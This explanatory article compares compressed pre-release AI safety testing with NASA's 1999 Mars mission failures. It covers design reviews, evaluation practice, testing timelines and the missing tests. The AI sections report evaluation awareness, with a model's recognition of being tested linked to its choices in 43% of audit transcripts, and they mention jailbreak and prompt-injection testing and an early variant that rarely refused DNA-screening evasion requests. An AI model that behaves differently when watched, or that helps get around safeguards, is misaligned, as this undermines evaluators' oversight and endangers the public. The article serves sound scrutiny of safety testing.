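# Shortened Safety Testing Before AI Releases, Compared With Spacecraft Programs

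## Testing before a launch and before an AI release

Shortened safety testing means that a developer leaves out checks it had planned, or would normally make, before a launch or release. This usually happens when managers keep the planned date even though the work is late. Testing comes near the end of a project, so delays in design and construction leave less time for it.

Pressure to shorten testing before launch is well documented in NASA's low-cost missions of the 1990s, several of which failed at Mars in 1999, and in Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. More recently, journalists and outside testers have reported similar pressure at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The parallel is limited because a company can often patch or withdraw a model after release, while engineers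 cannot retrieve a lander from Mars. However, patching or withdrawing a model does not undo the harm it has already caused.

### From design review to launch

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its stated requirements, through test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. They validate it by checking that it does what is needed in the conditions it will meet. Suppose a Mars lander's parachute is required to open safely at 400 meters per second. Engineers can verify this by opening the parachute at that speed or, more cheaply, by calculating the loads on it. To validate it, they have to find out whether the lander will be moving at that speed when the parachute opens, in air as thin as that of Mars, and whether the lander then slows down enough to land. If the required speed is wrong, the parachute can pass every verification test and still fail.

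Work on a spacecraft follows a fairly settled order. It starts with design reviews, in which experienced engineers go through the drawings, calculations and test plan, typically once for the preliminary design and again before construction. Engineers then test the components by shaking, heating, cooling and running each valve, sensor and circuit board, often under harsher conditions than those expected in flight.

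Once engineers have assembled the spacecraft, they run an integrated system test, which may include time in a vacuum chamber and on a vibration table, and rehearsals of the mission with the flight software running. This catches faults that component tests can't, because two parts can each meet their own requirements and still not work together. The rule is "test as you fly", which means testing the system in the configuration, sequence and conditions in which it will operate. If engineers find a fault and repair it, the rule implies that they should run the test again, because the repaired spacecraft differs from the one they tested.

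The final step is the readiness review, a formal meeting at which officials examine the evidence and approve, delay or refuse the launch. If any requirements are still unmet, the project needs a waiver, which is formal permission to depart from a requirement, with a named person accepting the risk. Projects also keep margin, which is time, money, mass or performance held in reserve for unforeseen problems. System tests come late, so they depend on the margin that earlier stages have not used.

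### "Faster, better, cheaper"

"Faster, better, cheaper" (FBC) was NASA's policy, from 1992, of flying more missions that were smaller, quicker to build and less expensive. On May 28, 1992, about two months after becoming NASA's Administrator, Daniel Goldin asked staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), NASA's California center for planetary missions, "How can we do everything better, faster, cheaper, without compromising safety?" Safety here meant the success of the mission, according to NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000), written by a panel that reviewed the program after the Mars failures.

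One argument for FBC was that it spread risk. If an agency divides its work among ten small missions instead of one large one, a single failure loses a tenth of the work rather than all of it. Frequent flights also let engineers use what they learn from one mission in the next. Goldin also wanted more new technology and less management from headquarters, and he told project managers that it was "OK to fail", a remark that caused trouble. Tony Spear, who had managed the successful Mars Pathfinder landing of 1997, studied FBC at Goldin's request in 1999 and 2000. Spear wrote in *NASA FBC Task Final Report* that Goldin had meant to encourage difficult missions with a high reward, and he distinguished failures in these from failures caused by mistakes in engineering or management.

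Very little of the policy was written down, and the written part did not call for less testing. The assessment team found no established definition of FBC and had to write its own. In the team's version, "faster" meant removing inefficient or redundant steps, and test-as-you-fly was among the practices to keep. Spear likewise ruled out shortcuts around important tests. Both definitions, however, date from the end of the decade. Spear found in his interviews and workshops that "everyone had his or her pet definition", and some people argued that a project could be any two of faster, better and cheaper, but never all three.

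NASA's team found that project managers had therefore been setting the policy for themselves. An instruction to cut redundant work depends on managers judging correctly which work is redundant, and a manager short of money could drop a test that the mission needed while sincerely believing that headquarters wanted this. Of the six deep space missions that JPL had flown under FBC by early 2000, three succeeded and three failed. The team recommended keeping the policy and applying it properly.

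### From checkpoint to system card

A pre-release safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer runs on a model's dangerous abilities, behavior and safeguards before releasing the model. It involves both verification and validation. A developer can verify that a model refuses every dangerous request on a fixed list, but no list can establish whether it will refuse the requests that real users think up, which is a question of validation.

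A developer's tests depend largely on its safety framework, a published policy that sets out the tests and safeguards it requires at each level of capability. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it is deployed, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. A model at Critical, the top level, can still be released. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model, as it explained in its *Safety overview*.

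In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI followed broadly similar steps before an AI release. Each company's steps overlapped far more than the stages of a spacecraft project do.

The developer first has to choose what to test. A model changes throughout training, and the developer saves versions along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, describes tests on several snapshots. Anthropic based its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

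Tests for dangerous abilities are either automated or run by people. To test for abilities relevant to biological weapons, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks. It treats a score above 0.80 on these as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a test of virology questions with images, where experts average 0.221, it scored 0.58. Human specialists also worked with the model on weapons scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With panels this small, including or leaving out one expert can noticeably change the results.

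A low score may only mean that the testers' elicitation was poor. Elicitation is the work of prompting, tooling or training a model so that a test shows what it can do. Refusals were a particular problem in Anthropic's biology tests, because a refusal looks the same as a lack of knowledge. For many of these tests, the company used a "helpful-only" version of the model without the usual safeguards, though this version still occasionally refused. The company also gave participants in the human-run tests web search and research tools.

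Developers also test how a model behaves when nobody is asking it for anything dangerous, for example whether it deceives users or ignores restrictions. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, complicates these tests because it may change how the model behaves. Spacecraft engineers don't have this problem, because hardware can't recognize a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) highlighted a figure from Anthropic's own results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for the slightly older Opus 5.5 was 36%.

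In adversarial testing, people or programs try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Some of these jailbreaks are spread over several conversation turns. Other tests use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while it works.

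Safeguard tests are supposed to find weaknesses before release, as one did when SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model was protected by its own training to refuse and by separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. One benchmark covered ways to evade the checks that DNA synthesis companies run on orders. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, while previous pre-release models had refused all of them, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness would have mattered mainly if someone got around the classifiers or had permission to use the model without them.

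SecureBio got access on October 26, sent preliminary findings on October 30, received updated variants on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. If access had begun a week later and the testing had taken just as long, the final report would have arrived three days after the release.

SecureBio is an external evaluator, a private or government organization that tests a developer's models from outside the company. Besides having outsiders test its models, OpenAI has them review its methods, and has subject experts try the model on tasks from their own work. The outside testers for GPT-6 Astra included the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private organization. Developers still do most of the work themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house.

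After testing, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A developer reports its tests and their results in a system card. Anthropic publishes the card alongside the release, so most outside readers see the evidence only after the company has acted on it.

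### Three forms of compression

A developer can compress testing by keeping the same list of tests but giving testers fewer days to run them, look into odd results and repeat them after a repair. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside evaluators say they get days with a model, down from weeks.

A developer can also run fewer tests, or smaller ones. After engineers corrected a wiring error in the Mars Polar Lander, for instance, they did not repeat the system test. In AI, Axios found that evaluators often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, which rules out large trials however many days they have. Some reductions are reasonable. Anthropic may omit uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task, for models that do not advance the frontier, because it considers the results unlikely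 to change its assessment. Skipping a test that could not change the decision does little harm, but someone has to judge this before seeing the result.

Shortened testing is hardest to notice when teams test something other than the final spacecraft or model. The list of completed tests looks full, but engineers may have run them on a simulator or a spare unit, or evaluators may have tested an earlier checkpoint. In Anthropic's human-run biology tests of Mythos 5.1, participants generally used an earlier snapshot, which the company considered representative of the final model.

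A helpful-only substitute measures ability more accurately than a model that keeps refusing. But testing the substitute doesn't show whether the public version will refuse, so the developer has to test that version too. SecureBio did both kinds of testing on GPT-6.2 Astra, using variants with the same checkpoint but different safeguards.

In practice the three forms overlap. Testers with four days will run fewer trials, and a long study may have to begin on an unfinished model to finish by the release date. The three forms still need different remedies, because another two weeks of testing does little good if the developer then releases a different model.

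### How the evidence differs

The evidence on spacecraft comes from published investigations. In early 2000, the Mars assessment team questioned managers and engineers at JPL, the contractor Lockheed Martin and NASA headquarters, and its report identifies specific tests that the projects skipped or left incomplete. But NASA's Administrator set the team's terms, and Mars Polar Lander sent back no data from its descent, so NASA could give only a most probable cause for its loss. Much of the evidence on AI comes from press reports, company documents and evaluators' statements. The testers who told Axios they had days instead of weeks spoke anonymously. System cards are detailed and first-hand, but the company that wants to release the model writes them. Evaluators such as SecureBio publish under their own names, but they need the developer's consent to see the next model, and Lawrence Chan,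 a former researcher at the evaluator METR, told Axios that they have to stay on the companies' "good side". Reports of rushed AI testing may well be accurate, but fewer people have been able to check them.

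## How fixed dates and budgets reduce testing

A planetary mission starts with most of its choices already made. The launch date depends on the positions of the planets, and a spacecraft can leave for Mars only during about one month in every 26. The rocket limits the spacecraft's weight. Scientists compete to put instruments on board, and the winning instruments determine what the spacecraft has to do. For the Mars missions of the late 1990s, NASA had also fixed the cost. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000), which reviewed the 1999 losses, argued that only margin and risk can then vary. A project uses margin to deal with problems as they come up, and has to accept the problems as risk if it has no margin.

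Deep Space 1, which tried out ion propulsion and other new technology, also had too little margin. But it didn't depend on a fixed planetary window, so its managers could reduce its requirements and delay the launch by several months. The mission succeeded. NASA's team judged that the risk would have been excessive without that freedom.

The argument depends on the assumption that the work can't be done more cheaply. A team that finds a cheaper way to do the same work gains margin without changing the launch date, rocket, instruments or budget, and supporters of Faster, Better, Cheaper (FBC) believed that NASA could find many such savings. The early missions suggest they were partly right. Still, a project in trouble a year before launch can't count on finding a cheaper method in time.

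### Why late work falls on testing

Testing suffers most from delays partly because it comes last and partly because a spacecraft can physically launch without it. If a fuel tank is missing, work stops until it arrives, but skipping a test has no immediate consequence, and no later one if the part works in flight.

Testing is also the stage most likely to need extra time, because many faults first appear then. Bitten (2008) found in *Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends* that costs grew most in the last phase before launch, by an average of 48%, as engineers tried to get hardware and software to work as designed. Bitten worked at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space programs.

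In a hypothetical project, managers have 24 months until a fixed launch date and plan 18 months of building and 6 of testing. If building runs over by 20%, or 3.6 months, testing shrinks to 2.4 months, a cut of 60%. The percentage cut is three times the percentage overrun because the plan gave building three times as long as testing. If building ran over by a third, there would be no time left for testing. If the project had started three months earlier and kept those months in reserve, the 20% overrun would use up the reserve and another 0.6 months, cutting testing by 10%.

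Overruns of this size are common. On average, the forty robotic science missions that Bitten reviewed took 22% longer and cost 27% more than planned. These figures cover whole projects, including testing.

Managers have more options in practice than in the example. They can add shifts, run tests side by side or begin testing some parts while others are unfinished. They also usually drop the tests they consider least useful, so losing 60% of the time needn't mean losing 60% of the benefit. But extra shifts and test equipment cost money, so managers may be unable to add them if the budget is fixed along with the date. Delay costs money too. Among missions without a restricted launch window, Bitten found that each 10% of delay was associated with about 12% of additional cost.

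### Too little money for Mars '98

JPL and Lockheed Martin built the Mars Climate Orbiter and the Mars Polar Lander as one project, Mars '98, for about $190 million in 1999 dollars. Mars Pathfinder, a single lander with a small rover, had cost about $200 million. Mars Global Surveyor, a single orbiter, had cost about $250 million, including the value of what it inherited from an earlier mission. Mars '98 carried about three times as much science as Pathfinder. NASA's team concluded that the project was underfunded by at least 30%.

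An aggressive proposal from Lockheed Martin was one of several reasons. Companies competing for a contract have an incentive to promise a lot for little money. Bitten saw possible signs of the same pressure in NASA's Discovery program, which chose its planetary missions by competition and whose cost overruns grew over successive rounds of selection.

The project also had little mass to spare. Its rocket could send 565 kilograms to Mars, compared with 950 for Pathfinder's. At the preliminary design review, Mars Polar Lander had a mass margin of only 15%, and its designers already knew of likely additions. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), written by an internal review board, called a margin of at least 25% prudent at that stage. Spacecraft tend to gain mass as their designs mature, by an average of 43% over early estimates in ten missions that Bitten reviewed. Removing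 mass took time that Mars '98 engineers and managers could otherwise have spent reducing risk.

The project had too few people to make up for this. JPL assigned about ten of its own staff and relied on Lockheed Martin for most of the work and supervision. Much of Lockheed Martin's development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few people worked 80. Many key technical areas each depended on one person, with no colleague who knew the subject well enough to catch a mistake. JPL's board thought that communication between groups had broken down as a result, and that people had too little time to consider the side effects of everyday decisions. A team that already works 60 hours a week can add little overtime when a test reveals an unexpected problem.

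To save money, the project also adopted a rule that analysis and modeling could substitute for system tests. The board considered the project's cost-saving rules sound on the whole, but in some cases the project had relied on models that nobody had thoroughly validated.

Some of the constraints were less fixed than they seemed. NASA headquarters gave JPL objectives, requirements and constraints for the Mars program, and JPL's managers took these as mandates. On Mars '98, they believed that costs could not increase. They responded by promoting the program and maintaining a good relationship with their customer. The assessment team believed they did this partly because they were afraid of losing business. Headquarters took the response as agreement. As a result, JPL never gave headquarters a rigorous risk assessment, and headquarters didn't seem to want bad news.

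Pathfinder's managers had also worked under a cost cap, but according to Spear, headquarters let them adjust the mission to fit it.

The orbits of Earth and Mars determined the launch window, but people in Washington set the budget and could have revisited it. An AI developer also chooses its release date, even if a competitor's plans make the date feel fixed.

### Whether faster and cheaper missions failed more often

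If the constraint argument is right, missions with tight dates and budgets should fail more often. The FBC record is the obvious test, but it includes only 16 missions, according to a count by Howard McCurdy, who published a book on the policy in 2001. Ward (2010) used this count to defend the policy in *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited*. Nine of the first ten missions succeeded, and then four out of five failed in 1999. In total, ten of the 16 succeeded (63%).

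Sixteen missions can't establish much. Even if they were independent trials of a single policy, ten successes would be compatible with a true success rate of roughly 35% to 85% (95% confidence interval). They weren't independent, since the two Mars '98 spacecraft shared a budget and a project manager, and the Deep Space 2 probes, also lost in 1999, traveled to Mars attached to the Polar Lander's cruise stage.

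It is just as hard to tell which cause mattered. Of the six missions that NASA's team examined, the three that failed had too little margin and inexperienced project managers who got too little help from senior staff. Pathfinder and Mars Global Surveyor had both margin and experienced managers. Deep Space 1 had an inexperienced manager but got extra time and help from senior staff. Since every mission either had both enough margin and enough experienced guidance or lacked both, comparing them can't separate the two effects.

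Ari Koeppel and Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, studied a larger sample of 90 NASA science missions launched between 1994 and 2023. According to Universe Today's *Why NASA’s Cheapest Missions Produce the Least Science*, nine missions that cost less than $100 million produced no science. Six missions costing between $100 million and $450 million failed, and none of the more expensive ones did. Cheaper missions failed more often, but a mission can be cheap for many reasons besides missing tests, such as leaving out backup parts.

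A spacecraft may also be cheap because it is simple, in which case there is less reason to expect it to fail. David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation therefore compared cost and development time with complexity. He presented the study in May 2000 and later published it as *A complexity-based risk assessment of low-cost planetary missions* (2003). It covered more than 40 American missions launched from 1990 to 1999, about half of them from outside NASA. Bearden ranked the spacecraft on 21 characteristics, such as mass, power and data rate, and averaged each one's ranks into an index from 0 (least complex) to 1 (most complex). He plotted cost and development time against the index, marking which missions had succeeded, failed or been impaired.

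More complex spacecraft cost more and took longer to develop. Bearden's curves accounted for about 80% of the variation in cost and 46% of the variation in development time. More complex missions also failed more often. In figures that Bitten reproduced, NASA missions that failed or were impaired had an average complexity of 0.93, compared with 0.58 for those that succeeded. The Aerospace Corporation came to use the term "no-fly zone" for missions with too little time or money for their complexity.

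Staff at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where FBC had worked better in the center's own small-satellite program, tried to reproduce the study and got different results. Smart, Fryer and Born (2001), in *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, reported that complexity accounted for 66% of the variation in cost but only 7% of the variation in development time. They used 14 characteristics, because several of Bearden's 21 measured nearly the same thing, and they lacked data on two missions. Such small changes could remove the link with time, which isn't reassuring. Only half of the failed missions were below average in cost or schedule for their complexity, about what would be expected by chance.

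A later version of the Aerospace Corporation's analysis included more missions and characteristics and fitted the data better. Bitten's curves accounted for 90% of the variation in cost and 72% in development time. This is good evidence that complex spacecraft usually need more time, but much weaker evidence that a spacecraft built in less time will fail, because a curve can fit costs and schedules closely without predicting which missions are lost.

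Individual missions show both the appeal of the method and its limits. Smart and colleagues used a list of spacecraft costs and development times, and estimated the complexity scores from published graphs. The table compares four of these missions with the values that Bearden's original curves give for the same complexity.

| Mission | Complexity | Cost in millions of 1997 dollars (curve) | Development in months (curve) | Outcome |
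|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Mars Pathfinder | 0.73 | 135 (39) | 36 (51) | Succeeded |
| Mars Polar Lander | 0.77 | 78 (46) | 30 (53) | Failed |
| NEAR, an asteroid mission | 0.89 | 67 (74) | 36 (62) | Succeeded |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | 0.89 | 78 (74) | 30 (62) | Failed |

Pathfinder and the Polar Lander were about equally complex, and both teams worked much faster than Bearden's curve suggests. Pathfinder had far more money and succeeded, which fits the idea that money can make up for a short schedule. But NEAR, which was as complex as the Climate Orbiter, also succeeded, with less money and only six more months. Both Mars '98 spacecraft cost more than the curve value, so the curves don't suggest that the program was underfunded. Pathfinder is probably a better comparison for a Mars lander than the curves are, because Bearden's sample included many small satellites, some designed to last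 only hours or days.

The method produced one forecast that people could check. NASA's twin Mars Exploration Rovers, launched in 2003, scored 0.81 for complexity and had 34 months of development, while successful missions of that complexity had typically taken 80 to 90 months. Before the rovers reached Mars, The Space Review's *Why is Mars so hard?* quoted an *Aviation Week* article that placed them in "a sea of red dots of failure" on the schedule chart. Bearden was more optimistic because he thought NASA had funded them adequately. NASA kept the launch date and the requirements and let the cost grow. The managers ran double and triple shifts and built extra test equipment, and the cost rose from $299 million to $420 million, according to Bitten. Both rovers landed in January 2004 and worked for years beyond their planned 90 days.

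*The effect of schedule constraints on the success of planetary missions* (2003), by Bitten, Bearden and two colleagues, compared 10 planetary missions with 56 in Earth orbit. The Earth-orbiting missions ran 38% over schedule on average and the planetary ones only 4%, presumably because a longer delay would have meant missing the launch window. Of the Earth-orbiting missions, 84% succeeded fully, 7% succeeded in part and 9% failed. Of the planetary missions, 30% succeeded fully, 40% succeeded in part and 30% failed.

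This comparison is the closest thing to a test of the constraint argument, and its result supports the argument. However, planetary missions have to navigate across hundreds of millions of kilometers and sometimes land, so they would probably fail more often even with unlimited time. There are also only ten planetary missions, so reclassifying one changes their success rate by ten percentage points. Bearden classed Mars Global Surveyor as impaired, for example, while NASA's team called it an extraordinary success. The comparison makes it likely that fixed dates add to the risk, but it can't show by how much.

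### The defense of the policy

Ward, an Air Force officer who wanted the Pentagon to buy equipment in a similar way, thought critics of FBC were using the wrong measure. He argued that an agency can make as many attempts as it can pay for, so it should be judged by how much success it gets for its money. By his account, all 16 FBC missions together cost less than Cassini, NASA's large mission to Saturn.

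Counting successes per dollar treats a small satellite and a Saturn orbiter as equal achievements. In *The legacy of Faster-Better-Cheaper*, Dillon and Madsen (2014) used a better measure, scientific papers per dollar. They examined all uncrewed NASA missions launched from 1974 to 2007 and found that FBC missions had produced more papers per dollar than the others, with or without weighting by citations.

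Koeppel and Dreier found that no planetary mission costing less than $100 million had led to a paper with more than 100 citations. This is weak evidence about the best-known FBC missions, because Pathfinder's development alone cost about twice that amount. They also compared classes of missions by their share of all influential papers, and a class that receives little money would have a small share even if it were efficient. According to Universe Today, the missions that produced influential results soonest cost between $250 million and $750 million.

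FBC was arguably good value for science, as long as a failure meant losing only the mission itself. Ward acknowledged that a low-cost program with many failures is unattractive when people are on board. It is also unattractive for an AI release that could harm people outside the company.

Others defended FBC by separating the policy from the way NASA had carried it out. NASA's team accepted the risks of new technology and valuable science, but not the risks of departing from sound engineering practice, including thorough testing. JPL's board warned against rejecting all the methods the projects had used to save money. Spear thought the failure rate was too high, but blamed most of the failures on mistakes rather than the difficulty of the missions.

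This defense can become circular. If a project that skips an important test is by definition no longer practicing FBC, no failure caused by skipping such a test can count against the policy. In practice, NASA capped costs and left inexperienced managers to work out what to give up.

Spear's more specific criticism avoids the problem because it concerns the caps themselves. He found that the first FBC missions fitted their budgets fairly well, but that NASA set the caps too low for some of the later ones, while funding was unstable and requirements kept growing. McCurdy similarly concluded that projects went badly when their leaders cut cost and time faster than they cut complexity. Mars '98 had this imbalance from the beginning.

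## The tests missing before the Mars losses of 1999

NASA lost three missions at Mars in 1999: the Mars Climate Orbiter in September, and the Mars Polar Lander and the two Deep Space 2 probes in December. Investigators found important gaps in the testing of all three. Managers had chosen to skip some tests to save time or money. In other cases, engineers had run a faulty test and not repeated it, or hadn't realized they needed a test. A tight schedule explains those gaps only indirectly.

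### Mars Polar Lander

The lander was supposed to descend by parachute and then brake with twelve small engines. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or they could tip the lander over. Each of the three legs therefore had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and a signal from any one leg was enough to stop the engines.

The legs unfolded while the lander was still on its parachute, and the jolt could make a sensor give a false touchdown signal, typically for 5 to 33 milliseconds. Engineers had seen this in tests. The software was supposed to ignore any signal from above 40 meters, but an error allowed an early signal to take effect later:

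1. Starting before the lander entered the atmosphere, the software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. Two touchdown readings in a row set an indicator for that leg to "true".
2. When the legs unfolded, a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two such readings. The signal then stopped, but the software had no instruction to set the indicator back to "false".
3. At 40 meters, about a minute later, the software looked for broken sensors by checking whether any of them was still signaling touchdown. The false signal was long over, so the sensor passed.
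4. The software then allowed the engines to stop as soon as a working sensor had a "true" indicator. The indicator had been "true" since the legs unfolded, so the engines stopped immediately.

JPL's review board concluded that this was the probable cause of the loss. The lander would have been descending at 13 meters per second when its engines stopped, and would have hit the ground at about 22 meters per second (50 miles per hour) instead of the planned 2.5 meters per second. Engineers working on the next lander, planned for 2001, later fixed the error with one line of code that resets the indicator.

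The error survived partly because engineers left out a rule when they turned the project's system requirements into software requirements. The rule forbade using the touchdown data until the lander was close to the ground. Testers checked the software against the requirements that lacked this rule, and it met them. Even the original rule didn't mention false signals, so a programmer reading it might not have known its purpose.

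On June 16, 1997, a test of the legs had shown the false signal. Two weeks later, engineers went through the touchdown code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signal, wasn't there. The team did test the software with a sensor stuck on permanently. It handled this correctly, which gave the engineers some confidence in it.

Engineers had their best chance of finding the error on June 4, 1998, when they unfolded the Mars Polar Lander's legs with the flight software running. A mistake in a drawing had led technicians to wire the touchdown sensors incorrectly, so no signals got through. The technicians noticed this when they pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing and the software detected nothing. They corrected the wiring, pushed on the footpads again and got a touchdown signal. But nobody unfolded the legs again, although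 the launch was seven months away.

JPL's board thought that repeating the test might have revealed the error. After the loss, engineers unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and each time at least one leg gave a false signal of 25 milliseconds or more. A repeat in 1998 would therefore probably have produced the signal, though someone would still have had to notice and understand it. Engineers eventually found the error by accident during a test on the 2001 lander, when one of them pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised that the engines later shut down prematurely.

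The lander sent no data during its descent because the project had decided, with senior managers' agreement, to spend nothing on equipment that didn't directly help it land. The board had little doubt about the cause, but without such data it couldn't rule out other failures, such as a loss of control as fuel shifted between the tanks. NASA's assessment team was almost certain that if the lander got as far as firing its engines, they stopped too early. A group of JPL experts had considered this failure before the landing but hadn't found the error.

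### Deep Space 2

NASA sent the two Deep Space 2 probes, each about the size of a basketball, to Mars to test ten new technologies. They had no parachutes and were to hit the ground at about 200 meters per second. The front part of each probe would go up to a meter into the ground, while the rear part, with the batteries and radio, would stay at the surface. Engineers designed the rear part to survive a shock of about 60,000 times Earth's gravity.

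Calculations are unreliable for shocks this large. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the same review board's account of both missions, calls impact testing the only reliable way to verify such a design. The project ran more than 50 impact tests, and they were useful. For example, engineers changed the rear cover's material and design after an early version was seriously damaged. But they ran the tests with the power off, and generally on parts or representative hardware.

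The original plan also included an impact test of a complete probe with its power on. The project dropped this test midway through development because it was short of time and could use the probe for other tests that wouldn't destroy it. Staff discussed the decision openly at a risk review in June 1998. Senior managers at JPL and NASA headquarters agreed to it.

The project skipped other tests because parts were late. Engineers had abandoned the probes' original radio after technical problems, and its replacement, based on cell phone technology, wasn't ready in time for the impact tests of the whole probe. They had tested the new radio's components, but many of these didn't work electrically, so the tests could show only whether those components stayed in one piece. The project argued that the radio would survive because similar electronics had.

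The flight batteries, eight cells per probe, also arrived very late, and the project never impact-tested that batch. It relied on tests of eight cells from an earlier batch of the same design. One suffered internal damage but didn't fail completely. Eight cells are too few to establish much. Even if 30% of such cells failed on impact, a test of eight would show no failures about 6% of the time.

JPL's board reported that the project team saw missing the launch as the only alternative to flying an untested radio. The team presented its reasoning at two peer reviews and three project reviews, and upper management at JPL and NASA agreed to go ahead.

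It is unclear whether the missing tests would have saved the probes. Neither sent a signal from Mars, and the board found four plausible explanations. A powered impact test could have exposed one, a failure of the electronics or batteries. It probably wouldn't have shown that a probe could bounce off ice, or land on its side with its antenna in a bad position. The fourth was an electrical breakdown around the antenna in the thin Martian air. Engineers could have checked for this in a low-pressure chamber, but they had only calculated the risk.

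Still, the deleted test was particularly important for a mission meant to prove new technology. Without it, NASA had no direct evidence from ground testing that a complete probe could work after an impact, and the mission to Mars provided none. NASA's assessment team concluded that the probes had not been ready for launch.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

The orbiter used spinning wheels to control the direction it faced. Sunlight pushed unevenly on its single solar panel, so the wheels built up momentum, which the orbiter removed by firing small thrusters. Each firing also changed its path slightly. A program on the ground calculated the push from each firing, and navigators at JPL used the results to estimate the orbiter's position.

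The program gave its results in pound-force seconds, but the project's specification required newton-seconds, and the navigation software treated the figures as newton-seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. The firings were also 10 to 14 times more frequent than they had expected. They intended the orbiter to pass 226 kilometers above Mars on arrival, and engineers considered 80 kilometers the lowest survivable altitude. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the orbiter came within about 57 kilometers of the surface.

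The missing check was an end-to-end test of the ground program. Testers could have entered a thruster firing of known strength, followed the result through to the navigation software and compared it with the correct answer. An error by a factor of 4.45 would have been hard to miss. The mishap board found no sign that anyone had run such a test, and testers had not properly used the specification that gave the units. The board blamed this partly on poor training, since staff didn't appreciate that the program was critical to the mission or know how to test it end to end.

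The board did not report any decision to drop the test. In its second report, NASA (2000), the board wrote that the Mars program had accepted large cuts in money and staff, and that the project had not been disciplined enough in its validation work to make up for the added risk.

Unlike the lander's error, this one produced warning signs during the flight. For the first four months, faults in the program's files kept navigators from using them. They started using the files in April 1999 and within a week saw signs that the program was underestimating the effect of the firings. But they couldn't measure the error directly, because radio tracking showed how fast the spacecraft was moving toward or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed it mostly sideways.

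The spacecraft's software calculated the same pushes in the correct units and sent the results to Earth. Comparing these results with the ground program's might have revealed the error, but the navigators didn't learn about them until long after launch. They had joined the project shortly before launch and had not helped test the ground software. They also handled the discrepancies by e-mail instead of filing a formal report. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for the agency's staff, notes that the navigators discussed their concerns among themselves but did not fully pass them on to the spacecraft team or to managers. They consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies on September 27, four days after the loss, and the units error was found two days later.

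The team had one more chance to save the orbiter, by raising its path with an emergency maneuver. In the last week of flight, the navigators' estimate of its closest approach to Mars fell to between 150 and 170 kilometers, and about an hour before arrival it fell to as little as 110. The team discussed the maneuver but had not completed the analysis, tests and procedures for it. The maneuver would also have disrupted the planned entry into orbit, and possibly left too little time to get the orbiter into position to relay the Polar Lander's data. The schedule did contribute to the loss here, though only after launch. NASA's mishap board also thought that people had not understood how badly the spacecraft needed the maneuver.

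### Deliberate cuts and mistakes

Mars '98 managers had allowed analysis to replace some tests, and the results were mixed. JPL's board rated how well the project had checked 44 functions that the lander needed, from launch to its first hours on Mars. Of the 13 functions that engineers had checked by analysis, the board considered the work inadequate for eight. Of the 27 they had tested, it considered the work inadequate for five. (They had checked the other four by comparison with earlier hardware or not at all, and one of these was inadequate.)

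This comparison probably makes analysis look worse than it was, because engineers relied on it most for things that are hard to test on Earth, such as the movement of fuel during a landing. Some of the gaps were still serious. Because a thermal model contained an error and a vacuum test used too few temperature sensors, engineers did not notice major mistakes in the heating of the propulsion system until after launch. The team dealt with one mistake before the landing, but another left investigators worried that fuel had drained unevenly from the tanks.

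Replacing a test with analysis and deleting the probes' impact test were both deliberate choices. Someone weighed the savings against the risk, and a senior manager could have refused. For Deep Space 2, the process for approving risks worked as intended in that the right people knew about the risk and accepted it, but their approval did not make the probes more likely to survive.

By contrast, no one has established that the failure to repeat the lander's leg test was meant to save time or money, and JPL's board described no such decision. The technicians had found a fault, fixed it and confirmed the fix with a simpler test, which may have seemed enough. *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), an entry in NASA's collection of lessons learned, advised projects to rerun tests after correcting them unless there is a clear reason not to. Under this rule, a project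 can still skip a repeat, but someone has to decide to skip it and explain why.

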